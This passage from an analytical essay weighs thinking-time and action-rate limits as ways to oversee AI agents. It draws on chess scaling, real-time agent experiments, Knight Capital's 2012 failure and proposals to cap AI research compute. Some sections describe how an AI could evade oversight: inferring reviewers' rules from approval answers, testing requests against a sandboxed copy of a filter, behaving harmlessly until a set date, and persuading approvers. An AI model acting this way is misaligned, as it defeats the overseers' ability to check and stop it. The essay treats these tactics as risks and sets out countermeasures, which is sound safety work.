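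Because the researchers picked tasks in which a few seconds matter, the real-time figures overstate how much delay would hurt performance in ordinary office work. An AI allowed to act only once a day is closer to the paused-clock condition. It can reason for ten minutes before each action, and in most organisations little will have changed by the time it finishes. The drop from 70% to 14% therefore shows how much a thinking limit can hurt performance in a fast-moving setting, but it gives no reason to expect that an action limit would make an AI's plans worse.

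### Agents that learn to work against the clock

In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a conflict between making good decisions and making them in time. Their test environment, Real-Time Reasoning Gym, had three simple games in which the agent crossed a busy road, steered a snake or cooked with a partner. Each game moved on after the agent had generated a set number of tokens, whether or not it had chosen an action.

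One agent used R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with no limit on its planning time. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score fell from 0.92 when the game allowed 32,000 tokens per step to 0.05 when it allowed 4,000. By the time it finished a sensible plan, the situation had changed, and it would steer the snake into a wall. Another agent used DeepSeek's V3, which answers without long reasoning. It responded in time at every pace, but its score dropped from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

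Wen and colleagues then combined the two, letting the planner reason without interruption while the fast model read its unfinished notes and chose an action before each deadline. At the fastest pace, the pair scored 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the planner alone. On the hardest games, it scored 0.50, compared with 0.15 for the fast model alone. The pair still led when the researchers replaced the token count with real time and advanced the game every six minutes.

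The experiments used only DeepSeek models, because the method needs access to the planner's raw reasoning and other leading companies don't provide it. The result still matters for controlling an AI by slowing its thinking, because a large, slow planner loses much less performance if a quick and fairly simple helper can act on its half-finished plans. If the limit applies to the planner but not the helper, the combined system may stay effective at a speed that would have disabled the planner alone.

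*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) came close to the experiment that Leong's commenter had asked for. The researchers trained copies of a small language model, with four billion weights, to play Snake and Frogger, a game about crossing a road. Some copies trained in games that paused while they reasoned. Others trained in games that kept moving, and they saw each change as it happened while they were still reasoning. For these copies, the pace rose gradually during training. The researchers then tested all the copies at several speeds, from one game step per 400 tokens to one per 50.

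At the fastest pace, the copies that had trained in a world that paused while they thought lost at least 97% of their reward. Those that had trained in a world that kept moving lost 18% on the kinds of task they had practised and 31% on a new kind. In a new Frogger task at the fastest pace, the first group won no games and the second won 69%. The researchers attributed all of the first group's losses in Frogger to being hit by a car while still thinking, and none to a mistake in reasoning.

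This strongly supports the commenter. Two agents with the same starting model and the same number of training steps differed enormously in how well they coped with being slow, and only practice set them apart. The experiment used one small model in two simple games, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a large model, though the direction probably does. A company that had to run a slowed model would have a strong commercial reason to train it for that pace, so tests on models without such training would overstate how much the limit holds the company's model back.

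### Chess and the value of a doubling

In chess, each side makes one move per turn, however fast it thinks, so extra computation can improve play only through better choices. This makes chess a good model of an AI that thinks at machine speed but acts only when the rules allow.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports how one engine's strength grew with the number of positions it searched before each move. Playing on learned intuition alone, with no search, it was rated 1,658 Elo. When it searched 100,000 positions per move, which took under five seconds on a gaming PC's graphics card, it reached 3,251. The first 10,000 positions added 1,456 points, and the next 90,000 added only 137, or about 41 for each doubling of the number searched.

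Other estimates are higher. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses a rule from the developers of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, that a gain of *E* Elo points is equivalent to a speed-up of exp(*E*/143). By this rule, doubling the speed is worth about 99 points. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) traces chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and finds a gain of 242 points for every tenfold increase in computing power. It also quotes the team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, who had planned on 200.

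| Estimate | Elo per tenfold increase | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish developers' rule | 329 | 99 |
| Chess programs, 1957 to 2019 | 242 | 73 |
| Deep Blue team's planning figure | 200 | 60 |
| Self-play engine, from 10,000 to 100,000 searches | 137 | 41 |

The historical figure is the least suitable for judging a longer interval because it compares different programs, and the later ones had better algorithms as well as faster machines. The self-play engine is the cleanest case because only the amount of search changed, and its figure is the lowest. Doubling from 50,000 to 100,000 searches helps much less than doubling near the bottom of the range, so no single figure applies to every interval.

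In the example of an AI with 200 times as much thinking time as its reviewers, the AI has a lead of 7.6 doublings. If each doubling adds between 41 and 99 Elo points, the total advantage is between 315 and 757 points, which gives an expected score between 86% and 99%. If the lead is only tenfold, as it was after adjusting for parallel work and a lower speed multiple, the expected score is between 69% and 87%. A large advantage in thinking time therefore improves chess results greatly, even though each doubling adds only a modest improvement.

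Extra thinking didn't fully make up for a weaker model. The self-play engine's developers also trained a much smaller version, which reached 2,873 Elo at 100,000 searches. The full engine had already passed 3,100 at 10,000. With a tenth of the search, the full engine would be expected to score about 80% against the small one. For overseers, this means that model quality and thinking time are partly interchangeable, but replacing quality takes a lot of extra time.

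It is harder to say whether people benefit from a slower game. In the discussion under Erdil's post on clock speeds, one commenter recalled that early chess engines did best when time was short. Given days for a move, strong human players gained more from the extra time than the engines did, because they searched fewer lines but chose them better. Overseers may still have that advantage in some fields, but human players no longer have it in chess. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that engines may go on gaining Elo almost indefinitely while their results against people hardly change, because beyond a certain strength they already win. Past that point, a longer interval helps neither side, since the engine wins without it and the human can't use it well enough to change the result.

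Some games also limit how well a machine can play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) finds that performance in Hex, a board game in which two players try to connect opposite sides, rises steeply with computation and then levels off at perfect play. That computation went into training, so the slope doesn't show how much thinking time helps, but no amount of thinking could take a player beyond perfect play either.

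### Language models with more tokens

Language models follow a broadly similar rule when people let them reason for longer. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* describes their gains as linear in the logarithm of run-time computation, so each doubling adds about the same amount to the score. A full day of reasoning is 144 times as long as ten minutes, or just over seven doublings, so if each doubling added 3 percentage points on some test, the longer run would score about 21 points higher.

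A smooth rule like this can hide sudden jumps on single tasks. For comparison with their own method, Schneider and colleagues trained an agent with a fixed thinking budget per action. It had to choose an action at every step of the game, so changing the budget did not change how often it acted. In a new Frogger task, it won 24% of games with 50 tokens per action, 27% with 100, 28% with 200 and 97% with 400. Apparently the problem takes a few hundred tokens to work through, and a shorter attempt is hardly better than a guess.

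Jumps in performance make it hard for an operator to choose an interval or a budget. If a test shows that a model gains nothing from twice the reasoning, the operator might conclude that a longer interval is harmless, even though the next doubling would let the model solve the problem. Averaging over many tasks hides these jumps because they occur at different points for different tasks.

Realtime-Bench also tested much larger models with the clock paused while they reasoned. More reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 42% to 58%, Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 60% to 70% and Claude Opus 5's from 62% to 70%. These are solid gains for what may have been a small amount of extra thought, since in the real-time runs Opus 5 took 5.2 seconds per decision with more reasoning and 3.7 with less. The comparison covers only seconds of thought, so it would be rash to extend the trend to an AI that deliberates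 for a day.

How a budget is imposed also affects the result. When Wen and colleagues cut R1 off at a fixed number of tokens, it was usually still working and so produced no action. It scored 0.01, while V3 scored 0.39 with no long reasoning. The model that Schneider and colleagues trained with a budget at least always made a move. A strict thinking budget may look very effective on a model that has never had one, then lose much of its effect once developers train for it, as a delay does.

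More reasoning doesn't always help. Wen and colleagues note that reasoning models commonly overthink, using far more tokens on a question than it needs. On an easy question, extra thought may add almost nothing. In these experiments, however, the clearest losses came from acting late. When Opus 5 reasoned more, its score fell from 44% to 30% on the token clock, but the same change raised its score when the environment waited for it. A model limited to acting at long intervals wouldn't be penalized this way, because it has to wait anyway.

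### How far the second premise holds

On this evidence, the second premise is broadly true, but the gains grow more slowly than the hours of thinking. Each doubling of an AI's thinking time improves its performance by a roughly constant amount or, as in the self-play engine, by a shrinking amount. These results fit the logarithmic and levelling-off curves from the arithmetic of the interval better than the square-root curve, so a very long interval is unlikely to keep widening the AI's lead over its overseers.

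That evidence is enough to support outplanning in the weak sense on many tasks, and current models may manage it with very little extra thought. There is much less evidence for the strong sense, because a chess player can't veto a move for being too hard to understand, and nobody in these experiments reviewed the AI's plans before it carried them out. More time to think could make an AI much better at winning without making it equally good at getting a plan past a suspicious reviewer. The test with planted harmful plans could settle this too, if an AI wrote the plans and the researchers varied how long it had to think.

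Chess also makes long deliberation look more useful than it would be in many other tasks. The engine has the complete rules and a full view of the board, so every position it examines could really occur. A model that spends a day planning a company's purchases may be working from incomplete or outdated information, and its best plan may depend on a supplier that went bankrupt that morning.

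## What an AI cannot plan without new information

The third premise is that the AI knows enough about the world for its plans to work. An action limit can undermine this premise, because looking something up, running a test and asking a colleague a question are all actions. An agent limited to six actions an hour can think continuously, but it can gather evidence at most six times an hour, and each time leaves one fewer action for anything else.

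Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, used Bayes' rule to argue that thinking can't replace evidence. The rule starts from a prior, which is how likely a system thinks each hypothesis is before it sees the data. It then raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the data well and lowers the others. A system can therefore predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from a better prior or having better data. More time to think helps only with the calculation, and stops helping once the calculation is exact. It can't improve the prior, which is by definition what the system believed beforehand. The data can always be improved, but the system has to interact with the world to do that.

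Suppose an agent wants to know whether anyone reviews payments on Friday evenings. It has no evidence either way, so it puts the chance at 50%. After a month of thought, 50% is still the right answer. Then it sees a payment from Friday evening wait until Monday. If such a delay happens 90% of the time when nobody reviews payments on Friday evenings and 20% of the time when somebody does, the chance that nobody reviews them then rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82%.

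No real system gets close to a perfect calculation, since it can't list all the hypotheses, so it may have data it hasn't fully used. Thinking helps until the system has learned all it can from its data, and people disagree about how soon that happens. Benthall therefore goes too far in concluding that worries about a self-improving superintelligence are misplaced and that policy should focus on who can access and store data.

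### Problems that thought can't solve alone

The technology writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem "thinkism". His 2008 essay *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, responds to a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI learns to design proteins within hours, orders samples from laboratories by email and has working nanotechnology a few days later.

Kelly replied that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing research, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and thinking faster doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulation can run faster than the process it models, but people still have to check it against the real process,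 which runs at its own pace. Kelly did expect AI to make science considerably faster, but he didn't expect instant results.

One step of the scenario, predicting the shapes of proteins, has since turned out to suit computation very well. AlphaFold does it in far less time than a laboratory needs to measure them, but its developers trained it on more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Existing data can evidently hold much more information than people have extracted from it, at least in fields where people have already taken the measurements.

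Luuk makes a similar argument about Archimedes, who was probably as brilliant as Einstein but could never have produced the theory of relativity because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus, centuries of planetary observations and the Michelson–Morley experiment on the speed of light. But notation and calculus are products of thought, and an Archimedes who thought ten thousand times as fast might have invented both. He would still have needed the observations and the experimental result.

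### Planning far ahead

A planner can also run short of evidence because the future is hard to predict. Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that extra skill at processing information helps less the further ahead a plan reaches. For example, an elaborate weather model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple one, but for a day several weeks away, neither does much better than the seasonal average. They expect the same in business and politics, where a plan's success depends on many people whose behavior is hard to predict. They therefore expect an AI to be a much better engineer than a person but to have little or no advantage as a chief executive.

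More computing power does little to extend a forecast when errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error has grown a hundredfold. That takes about 6.6 doublings, or 13 days. If better instruments make the starting error a hundred times smaller, the forecast lasts another 13 days. Extra thought extends the forecast only if it reduces the starting error, which depends mostly on measurements.

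This matters more under an action limit. An agent that acts every second hardly needs to predict anything because it can keep correcting its course, while one that acts once a month has to choose something that will still make sense in four weeks. A longer interval gives the AI more time to think, but it also makes the AI rely on longer forecasts, which extra thought improves least.

Some long plans don't need detailed forecasts, however. A casino makes money every year even though it can't predict a single spin of the wheel. The routing program that slowly made a firm dependent on it didn't need to predict what would happen on any particular day, because each week of ordinary use made the firm more dependent. A commenter on the essay objected that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that works, so it isn't enough to show that most of them fail.

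Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored 1.2 above. The executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If processing information were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. This is weak evidence about AI, because charm, contacts and luck help determine who leads a company, as well as judgement, and the differences among Swedish men are tiny compared with a hundredfold difference in speed. Barak and Edelman present their claims only as more likely true than false.

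### How much a few observations reveal

The best-known reply to this is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. It is set on an Earth where people as intelligent as Einstein are common. One night the stars begin to flicker in a code that carries one bit, a yes or no, per second. The flickering stops after six weeks and resumes ten years later. Each burst turns out to be one frame of a film from another universe. By the third frame, people have worked out much of that universe's physics.

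The senders are very slow. By the time they let humanity reply, people understand them well enough to persuade them to give humanity access to their internet. People then read the senders' physics papers, learn more from the experiments than the senders did, and pay a stranger to mix some vials that arrive by post. All this takes three of the senders' days, or half a billion human years, counting from their first attempts at conversation.

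Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of his data. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He thinks the limit on what anyone can learn from data is far beyond anything people have achieved. One more bit, or yes-or-no answer, can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. Telling a thousand equally likely hypotheses apart takes at least ten such answers, since nine can distinguish only 512.

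The fast thinkers in the story run about sixty billion times as fast as the senders, while Ultrafast mode is about a hundred times as fast as a person. The story is therefore a poor guide to what current systems could do, but it shows that limiting the number of actions an AI takes only loosely limits how much information it gets. Three frames of the film are about 1.6 megabytes, and an agent can download that much in one permitted action.

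Bostrom also thought that keeping information from a superintelligence would be an unreliable way to control it. As Luuk reports his view, a superintelligence could infer a great deal from little evidence, or even none. Luuk answers that discoveries made by reasoning became knowledge only once somebody confirmed them. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012. But Luuk defines knowledge as what experiments have confirmed, so part of this answer is true by definition. A planner doesn't need knowledge in that sense, because it can often act on something it is only 95% sure of.

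#### Watching and intervening

The writer titotal, a computational physicist, took the claim about the apple literally and tried to show that it fails. The first few frames contain a great deal of information, and might reveal that there are objects, that they have three dimensions and that they accelerate. But the twenty-first frame adds almost nothing to the first twenty. The film also fits many explanations besides gravity as Newton or Einstein described it. For example, the camera could be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might simply pull on everything.

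To tell whether masses attract each other, someone has to measure the attraction. Between two apples half a metre apart, the force is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times as hard. In the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish measured the pull between masses with a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. As titotal remarks, such an experiment has to be done deliberately.

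Yudkowsky's claim was weaker than the one titotal attacks. He wrote only that the AI would be considering general relativity, perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. But titotal's reply still holds for planning, because a planner gains little from listing the right hypothesis among many others if it can't tell which one is true.

An agent can learn by observing what happens anyway or by experimenting, which means changing something to see what follows. An agent that reads a shop's records may find that Friday refunds are rarely checked. This might be because the reviewer leaves early or because Friday refunds are small. The agent could test this by sending a large refund on a Friday, but that uses up an action, and the overseers can see it.

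Observations, by contrast, may not require the agent to act. If the harness adds every incoming email to the model's prompt, the agent receives new information without producing any output, so an action limit doesn't apply. An operator who wants to restrict what an agent learns has to restrict its inputs as well as its actions. Observation can also take the place of an experiment when the relevant conditions happen to vary naturally. Astronomers couldn't move Mercury, but its orbit differed slightly from Newton's prediction, and this was strong evidence for general relativity.

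### Getting by with fewer experiments

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that minds running a thousand times as fast as ours wouldn't produce technology a thousand times as fast. In their analogy, someone spends three hours on a shopping trip, two of them travelling by horse. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

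They argue that a fast thinker can also shorten the remaining hour by relying less on tests. An action limit would hinder some of the methods they list much more than others.

An AI can sometimes cope with missing information without taking extra actions. It may realise that earlier observations already contain the answer. It may also prepare for several possibilities at once, as engineers did when they programmed GPS satellites with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. This works well with one uncertain fact, but ten independent yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways, and few plans can allow for all of them.

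An AI can also get more information from each test. Suppose one of 1,000 samples is contaminated. Testing them one at a time could take 999 tests. If the AI instead mixes drops from half the samples and tests the mixture, it learns which half contains the contaminated one. Repeating this on the remaining samples finds it in ten tests. At one test a day, that takes ten days instead of almost three years. No method can guarantee fewer tests, because each result can at best halve the possibilities. An operator who assumes the AI will test one sample at a time could badly overestimate how long it needs.

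A cap on total actions prevents an AI from running many quick tests in parallel. Building a device that does the experiments by itself, such as a bacterium that follows radio signals, takes few actions by the AI, like uploading a program that sends ten thousand emails. But requiring approval for laboratory orders would give people a chance to stop it.

Yudkowsky and Soares point to space probes as evidence that people already plan more carefully when they can run few tests. Software engineers can test easily, so they experiment constantly and fix what breaks. Probe designers get very few launches, so they check everything beforehand and pack in as many instruments as they can. An AI under a strict action limit would probably work like a probe designer and try to use each request to answer many questions.

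Yudkowsky and Soares's historical examples are mixed. The Human Genome Project did most of its mapping in its last two years, using better methods and equipment. But it finished only two years ahead of its fifteen-year plan, a saving of 13%, and people had to build and run the equipment. Einstein's theory of general relativity is a better example. Yudkowsky and Soares say it took eight years to test the theory on new data, ending with photographs of a solar eclipse in 1919. They argue that the wait didn't delay any real progress, because Mercury's orbit had already confirmed the theory. The eight years start in 1911, when Einstein first calculated how far the sun should bend starlight. His figure was half the correct one, and he fixed it in 1915 by finishing the theory, without waiting for an eclipse.

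### A model of slow tests

Luuk built a simulation to estimate how much intelligence can help when every idea needs a test. An agent starts with some established facts and tries to add more. At each step:

1. The agent lists the ideas it hasn't tested and whose prerequisites it has already confirmed.
2. With probability β, its skill, it picks the idea that would help most. Otherwise it picks one at random.
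3. It tests the idea, which takes the same time however skilled the agent is.
4. If the idea helps, the agent keeps it and may gain access to further ideas. If not, the agent has wasted the time.

Let *r* be the share of ideas on the list that would help. An agent then picks a useful one with probability β + (1 − β)*r*. Comparing two agents with the same list gives the stronger one's advantage in speed:

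*M* = (β_high + (1 − β_high)*r*) / (β_low + (1 − β_low)*r*)

If a strong agent has a skill of 0.9, an ordinary one has 0.1, and a tenth of the ideas on the list are useful, the strong agent's advantage is (0.9 + 0.01)/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 4.8. The strong agent needs 1.1 tests for each success and the ordinary one needs 5.3. If half the ideas are useful, the advantage falls to 1.7, because even a random pick often works. If almost no ideas are useful, the advantage approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9, and can't go higher however hard the problem is.

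The full simulation has 100 real ideas and, in the harder settings, nine worthless ones for each real one. A test takes one unit of time in the digital setting and 100 in the physical one. Some runs add an authorization delay to ten of the ideas that the most others depend on. Those ten ideas take 20 times as long as usual in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one. The table gives the average time to find every available improvement.

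| Setting | Ordinary agent (β = 0.1) | Strong agent (β = 0.9) | Perfect chooser (β = 1) | Strong agent's advantage over ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with delays | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 times |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 times |

Even the perfect chooser needs 902 units in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Most of that difference comes from the assumption that physical tests take a hundred times as long, so the result illustrates Kelly's argument but doesn't add evidence for it.

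In the digital setting, the delays cut the strong agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8. Luuk describes this as a disproportionate burden on the more intelligent agent, which is true in relative terms, since its time rises almost fivefold while the ordinary agent's rises by about 60%. In absolute terms, the delays add more time for the ordinary agent (56 units, against 41 for the strong one), so the strong agent's lead grows from 80 units to 95. The extra 41 units help an overseer who needs a certain number of hours to react, but a rival trying to keep up with the strong agent falls further behind.

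#### Whether agents can plan around the delays

The agents in the simulation can postpone the delays but can't avoid them. They weigh each idea's benefit against the time it takes, so a skilled agent works through the quick ideas before the slow ones. Luuk counts the time until an agent has found everything, so the postponed delays still count in full. If a harmful outcome needed only the quick ideas, the agent would reach it before any delay applied. The delays therefore help only if they cover steps the harmful plan requires.

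A real agent would also have options that the simulated one lacks. It could submit several requests at once, or test other ideas while it waited. It might find another route to the same result, or persuade someone to approve a request early. On the other hand, nobody in the simulation refuses a request, so the delay only slows the agent. A real reviewer could use that time to stop the plan.

Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out races between competing developers and knowledge gained by reasoning alone. It also holds the length of a test fixed, although better instruments could shorten later tests. Leaving out reasoning matters most here, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom expect reasoning to replace many of the tests. But the model favors the strong agent by assuming it knows nine times out of ten which untested idea will work best. Luuk points out that an AI that was really short of evidence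 wouldn't know that.

The model also keeps the skill β fixed however long the agent waits, so it leaves out the benefit of longer thinking that chess engines show. The table gives some idea of how large that benefit could be. If thinking through the interval raised a strong agent's skill from 0.9 to a perfect 1, the agent would finish at most about a tenth sooner. If it raised an ordinary agent's skill from 0.1 to 0.9, that agent would finish almost nine times as fast. On these assumptions, time to think helps a mediocre planner a great deal but adds very little for an excellent one, which mostly has to wait for results.

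### Plans that need only known facts

All of this applies to plans that depend on facts the AI doesn't have. Luuk also ran a setting in which the agent already knew 70% of the facts and the list contained no added worthless ideas. The strong agent finished in 12.2 units, the ordinary agent in 22, and an agent that picked almost at random in 22.8. A planner needs little skill and few tests when nearly all the necessary facts are available.

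The routing program's plan to become irreplaceable would use several kinds of facts. The program may know from training how companies become dependent on a supplier, and an action limit can't take that knowledge away. It may not know who signs the firm's software contracts, but it could find out with one look at a staff directory. Even the drivers may not know how they would react to a new system of routes. To find out, the program would have to try the system and wait, perhaps for weeks, and an action limit could lengthen that wait. The third premise is therefore safest for plans that use general knowledge and weakest for those that need a new drug, a new material or a prediction of how particular people will behave.

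To outplan its overseers in the strong sense, an AI also needs information about them, such as what they check, when they are busy and what they let through. Little of this is likely to be in its training data, but the AI can learn it through ordinary work, because every request it sends to an approval gate gets an answer. If reviewers might be following any of a thousand equally likely rules, and each answer is only a yes or a no, the AI needs at least ten answers to identify the rule. At six requests an hour, that takes less than two hours, though in practice it would take longer because most ordinary requests reveal little. A reviewer who explains each refusal reveals much more, but an honest agent needs those explanations to do its job better.

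Software is the easiest part of the oversight for an agent to study. If the agent has a copy of the program that filters its requests, and the operator counts running code in a sandbox as thinking rather than acting, the agent can try out thousands of versions of a request between two permitted actions. None of those trials counts towards the action limit or reaches a reviewer. An operator can prevent this by keeping the filter and its records out of the agent's reach, and by counting sandbox runs as actions if they test anything resembling the filter. The agent would then have to test its requests on the real filter one at a time, and each would be logged.

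## Which limit addresses which risk

An AI that lacks the facts to make a long plan can still do a great deal of harm, because some harms require no plan. Whether it helps to limit how fast the AI thinks or how fast it acts depends on how the harm comes about, and for some risks neither limit helps much.

### Cascades: the Knight Capital failure

On 1 August 2012, a fault that ran for about 45 minutes in a program that did almost no thinking cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, described the events in its order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

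The program was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and didn't retest the old function. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the signal for switching Power Peg on, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work.

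When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it owed about $3.15 billion of other shares that it had sold without owning.

A thinking limit would not have helped here, because the router followed a fixed rule without deliberating. A computing cap tight enough to slow the orders would have worked only as a crude action limit, and it would also have slowed the seven healthy servers.

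Knight already had a suitable action limit, a $2 million position limit on the account where the stray shares piled up, but no automatic control enforced it. The unwanted positions grew by almost $2.5 million a second on average, so an enforced limit would have stopped the router in about a second. The SEC also notes that Knight lacked a simpler control that would have compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

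Knight relied on people instead. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight lost about $10 million a minute as the router kept trading while staff looked for the cause. They tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which set off Power Peg there as well.

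An action limit can't find a fault or stop staff from making it worse, but it reduces the money at risk while they look for it. A limit inside one firm also can't fully control a cascade that spreads between firms. Knight accounted for more than half of the trading in 37 stocks while their prices moved by over 10%, and other firms' programs had to trade at those prices. Several programs can still trigger one another even if each stays within its own limits.

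### Patient planning

The routing program that slowly made itself irreplaceable is the opposite case, because it put a great deal of thought into a few ordinary actions. A thinking budget reduces that planning, provided it covers all the decisions that the program's notes connect. An action limit gives the overseers time to review each step. It doesn't reduce the program's lead over them in thinking hours, as the interval arithmetic showed, but it helps if they use the time well or refuse what they don't understand.

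Both limits are weak against a plan that consists mostly of waiting. Osogami warns that an agent might behave harmlessly until a set date, by which time people have already deployed it in the real world. Reviewers would find nothing wrong with its early actions because those actions would be harmless, and a limit on thinking would do little because waiting takes no computation.

Luuk considers whether limiting intelligence might work better than limiting control, since less skilled agents took longer in all of his simulations. He argues that if an AI improves itself quickly, no operator can reduce its intelligence faster than it grows, so containment has to be in place beforehand. If it improves slowly enough for people to step in, he adds, limits on its actions and knowledge also have time to work. The first argument doesn't apply to a thinking budget that the operator sets before switching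 the system on, because that is containment in advance. The second shows that action limits would help, but not that thinking limits are unnecessary.

### AI research inside a developer

AI companies increasingly use AI systems to build better ones. The worry is that each generation speeds up work on the next until people no longer understand what they are building. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, finds empirical evidence for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says that people understand much less about how far such automation would speed up progress or what risks it might pose.

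An interval between actions does little to slow an AI that is doing AI research, because most of the work happens on the developer's own computers and a single permitted command can start a training run that lasts for weeks. An approval gate for large training runs would catch that command but miss most of the work. By one estimate, final training runs used only about a tenth of one company's research computation in one year, and the rest went to activities such as smaller experiments and generating data.

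In June 2026, the blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, proposed limiting research computation directly, with three layers:

1. A hard cap on the total computation each company may spend on AI research in a year, including failed runs.
2. A tax on computation just below the cap, which rises as a company approaches it and leaves small companies exempt.
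3. A cap on any single training run, so that a company can't put its whole allowance into one enormous model.

A company could earn a larger allowance by showing regulators that it can manage faster progress safely. The proposal allows the caps to rise over time because a short pause may achieve very little. Chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause on large training runs, so developers can jump ahead when it ends. The post calls this stored-up progress an overhang. According to the post, slower progress is most useful when dangerous abilities are close enough to study but haven't yet arrived, and a pause that ends before that period doesn't lengthen it.

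A company could evade the cap by labelling research as customer service or by splitting itself into several firms. Inspectors could make a rough check by subtracting the computation used for customers from the total its chips can do, but that fails if the customer figure is false. The limit on single training runs is a useful backstop because a huge run is hard to disguise. A company-level cap also slows only the leaders, as felipecalerof acknowledges, so their rivals catch up.

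The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests controlling shares of computation instead. For example, a developer might have to use 70% of its computing for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making its models more capable. The developer would have to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share, to avoid arguments about what counts as safety research. It would then have little reason to hide ordinary product research there, since it would pay the full cost and its competitors would get the benefit.

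Another option from the same group would let developers use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. This restricts which system does the thinking but not how much thinking it does. The rule also becomes stricter as progress speeds up. If some measure of research ability doubled every year, a nine-month-old model would be behind the newest one by a factor of 1.7, or 4.8 if it doubled every four months. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage the research or shape its successor to share its aims.

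These limits don't stop people from having ideas. Human researchers could keep making existing models cheaper to run, and companies could still learn from one another's published work.

### Harm by volume

Some actions are nearly harmless individually but do serious harm in bulk. Suppose one in 10,000 recipients of a scam email loses €1,000. A million emails would then cost a hundred people €100,000 in total.

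A cap of 1,000 emails a day is much stricter if all copies of an agent share it than if each copy has its own. If one email in 10,000 finds a victim, a shared cap allows one victim every ten days, while separate caps let 500 copies send 500,000 emails and find about 50 victims a day. A thinking limit helps only when each email needs new text. Capping all copies together at 100 tokens per second limits them to about 43,000 new 200-token emails a day, but they can still send a single 200-token template to a million people.

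Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups but no automatic limit for the whole firm. The rule it broke requires brokers to control total exposure for each customer and for the firm, which is the right model for AI agents. A separate limit for each server would have allowed up to eight times the loss once staff had spread the fault to all eight servers.

Neither limit covers copies run by unrelated customers, unless an email provider or a payment network counts the total.

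### A single irreversible act or a persuasive message

A rate limit can't prevent harm that takes only one action. An agent allowed to act once a year can still delete a company's only backup. To prevent this, the operator needs a cap on the size of each action or an approval gate. The AI Futures Project makes the same point about safety inspections, which can't rely on checking afterwards when a single failure is both irreversible and unacceptable. A delay before the deletion takes effect can also help, if somebody notices it in time.

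Thinking limits offer little protection against an agent deleting a backup, because the deletion takes one short command. They could make an accident more likely if the agent has too little thinking budget left to check whether another backup exists.

Persuasion is harder to control with a gate, because a harmful message may persuade the person who is supposed to stop it. Luuk proposes making sure that winning over one person is never enough to gain control of a critical system. Organisations could require several people to approve the same step, confirm requests through a separate channel, or protect the system with a physical key. Suppose each of two approvers wrongly says yes 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both wrongly say yes once in 400 cases. But if the same argument persuades both, the second approver adds no protection, so it makes sense for the second to judge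 the request without reading the agent's case for it.

These precautions protect systems that an organisation controls, but not someone whom a chatbot persuades to send away his savings, because nobody else has to approve the payment.

### Overseers with too many requests

Approval gates create their own risk, because reviewers may have too little time for each request. Suppose twenty agents each send six requests an hour around the clock, which makes 2,880 a day. Five reviewers working eight hours each have 50 seconds per request. Doubling the interval between requests gives them 100 seconds. Keeping the original interval but requiring approval for only one request in fifty gives them more than 40 minutes. Choosing carefully which requests need approval therefore helps far more than slowing the agents down.

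A thinking budget alone can make the overload worse, because agents that decide sooner also make their requests sooner. A cap on tokens per second reduces the number of requests if thinking time limits the agents' speed.

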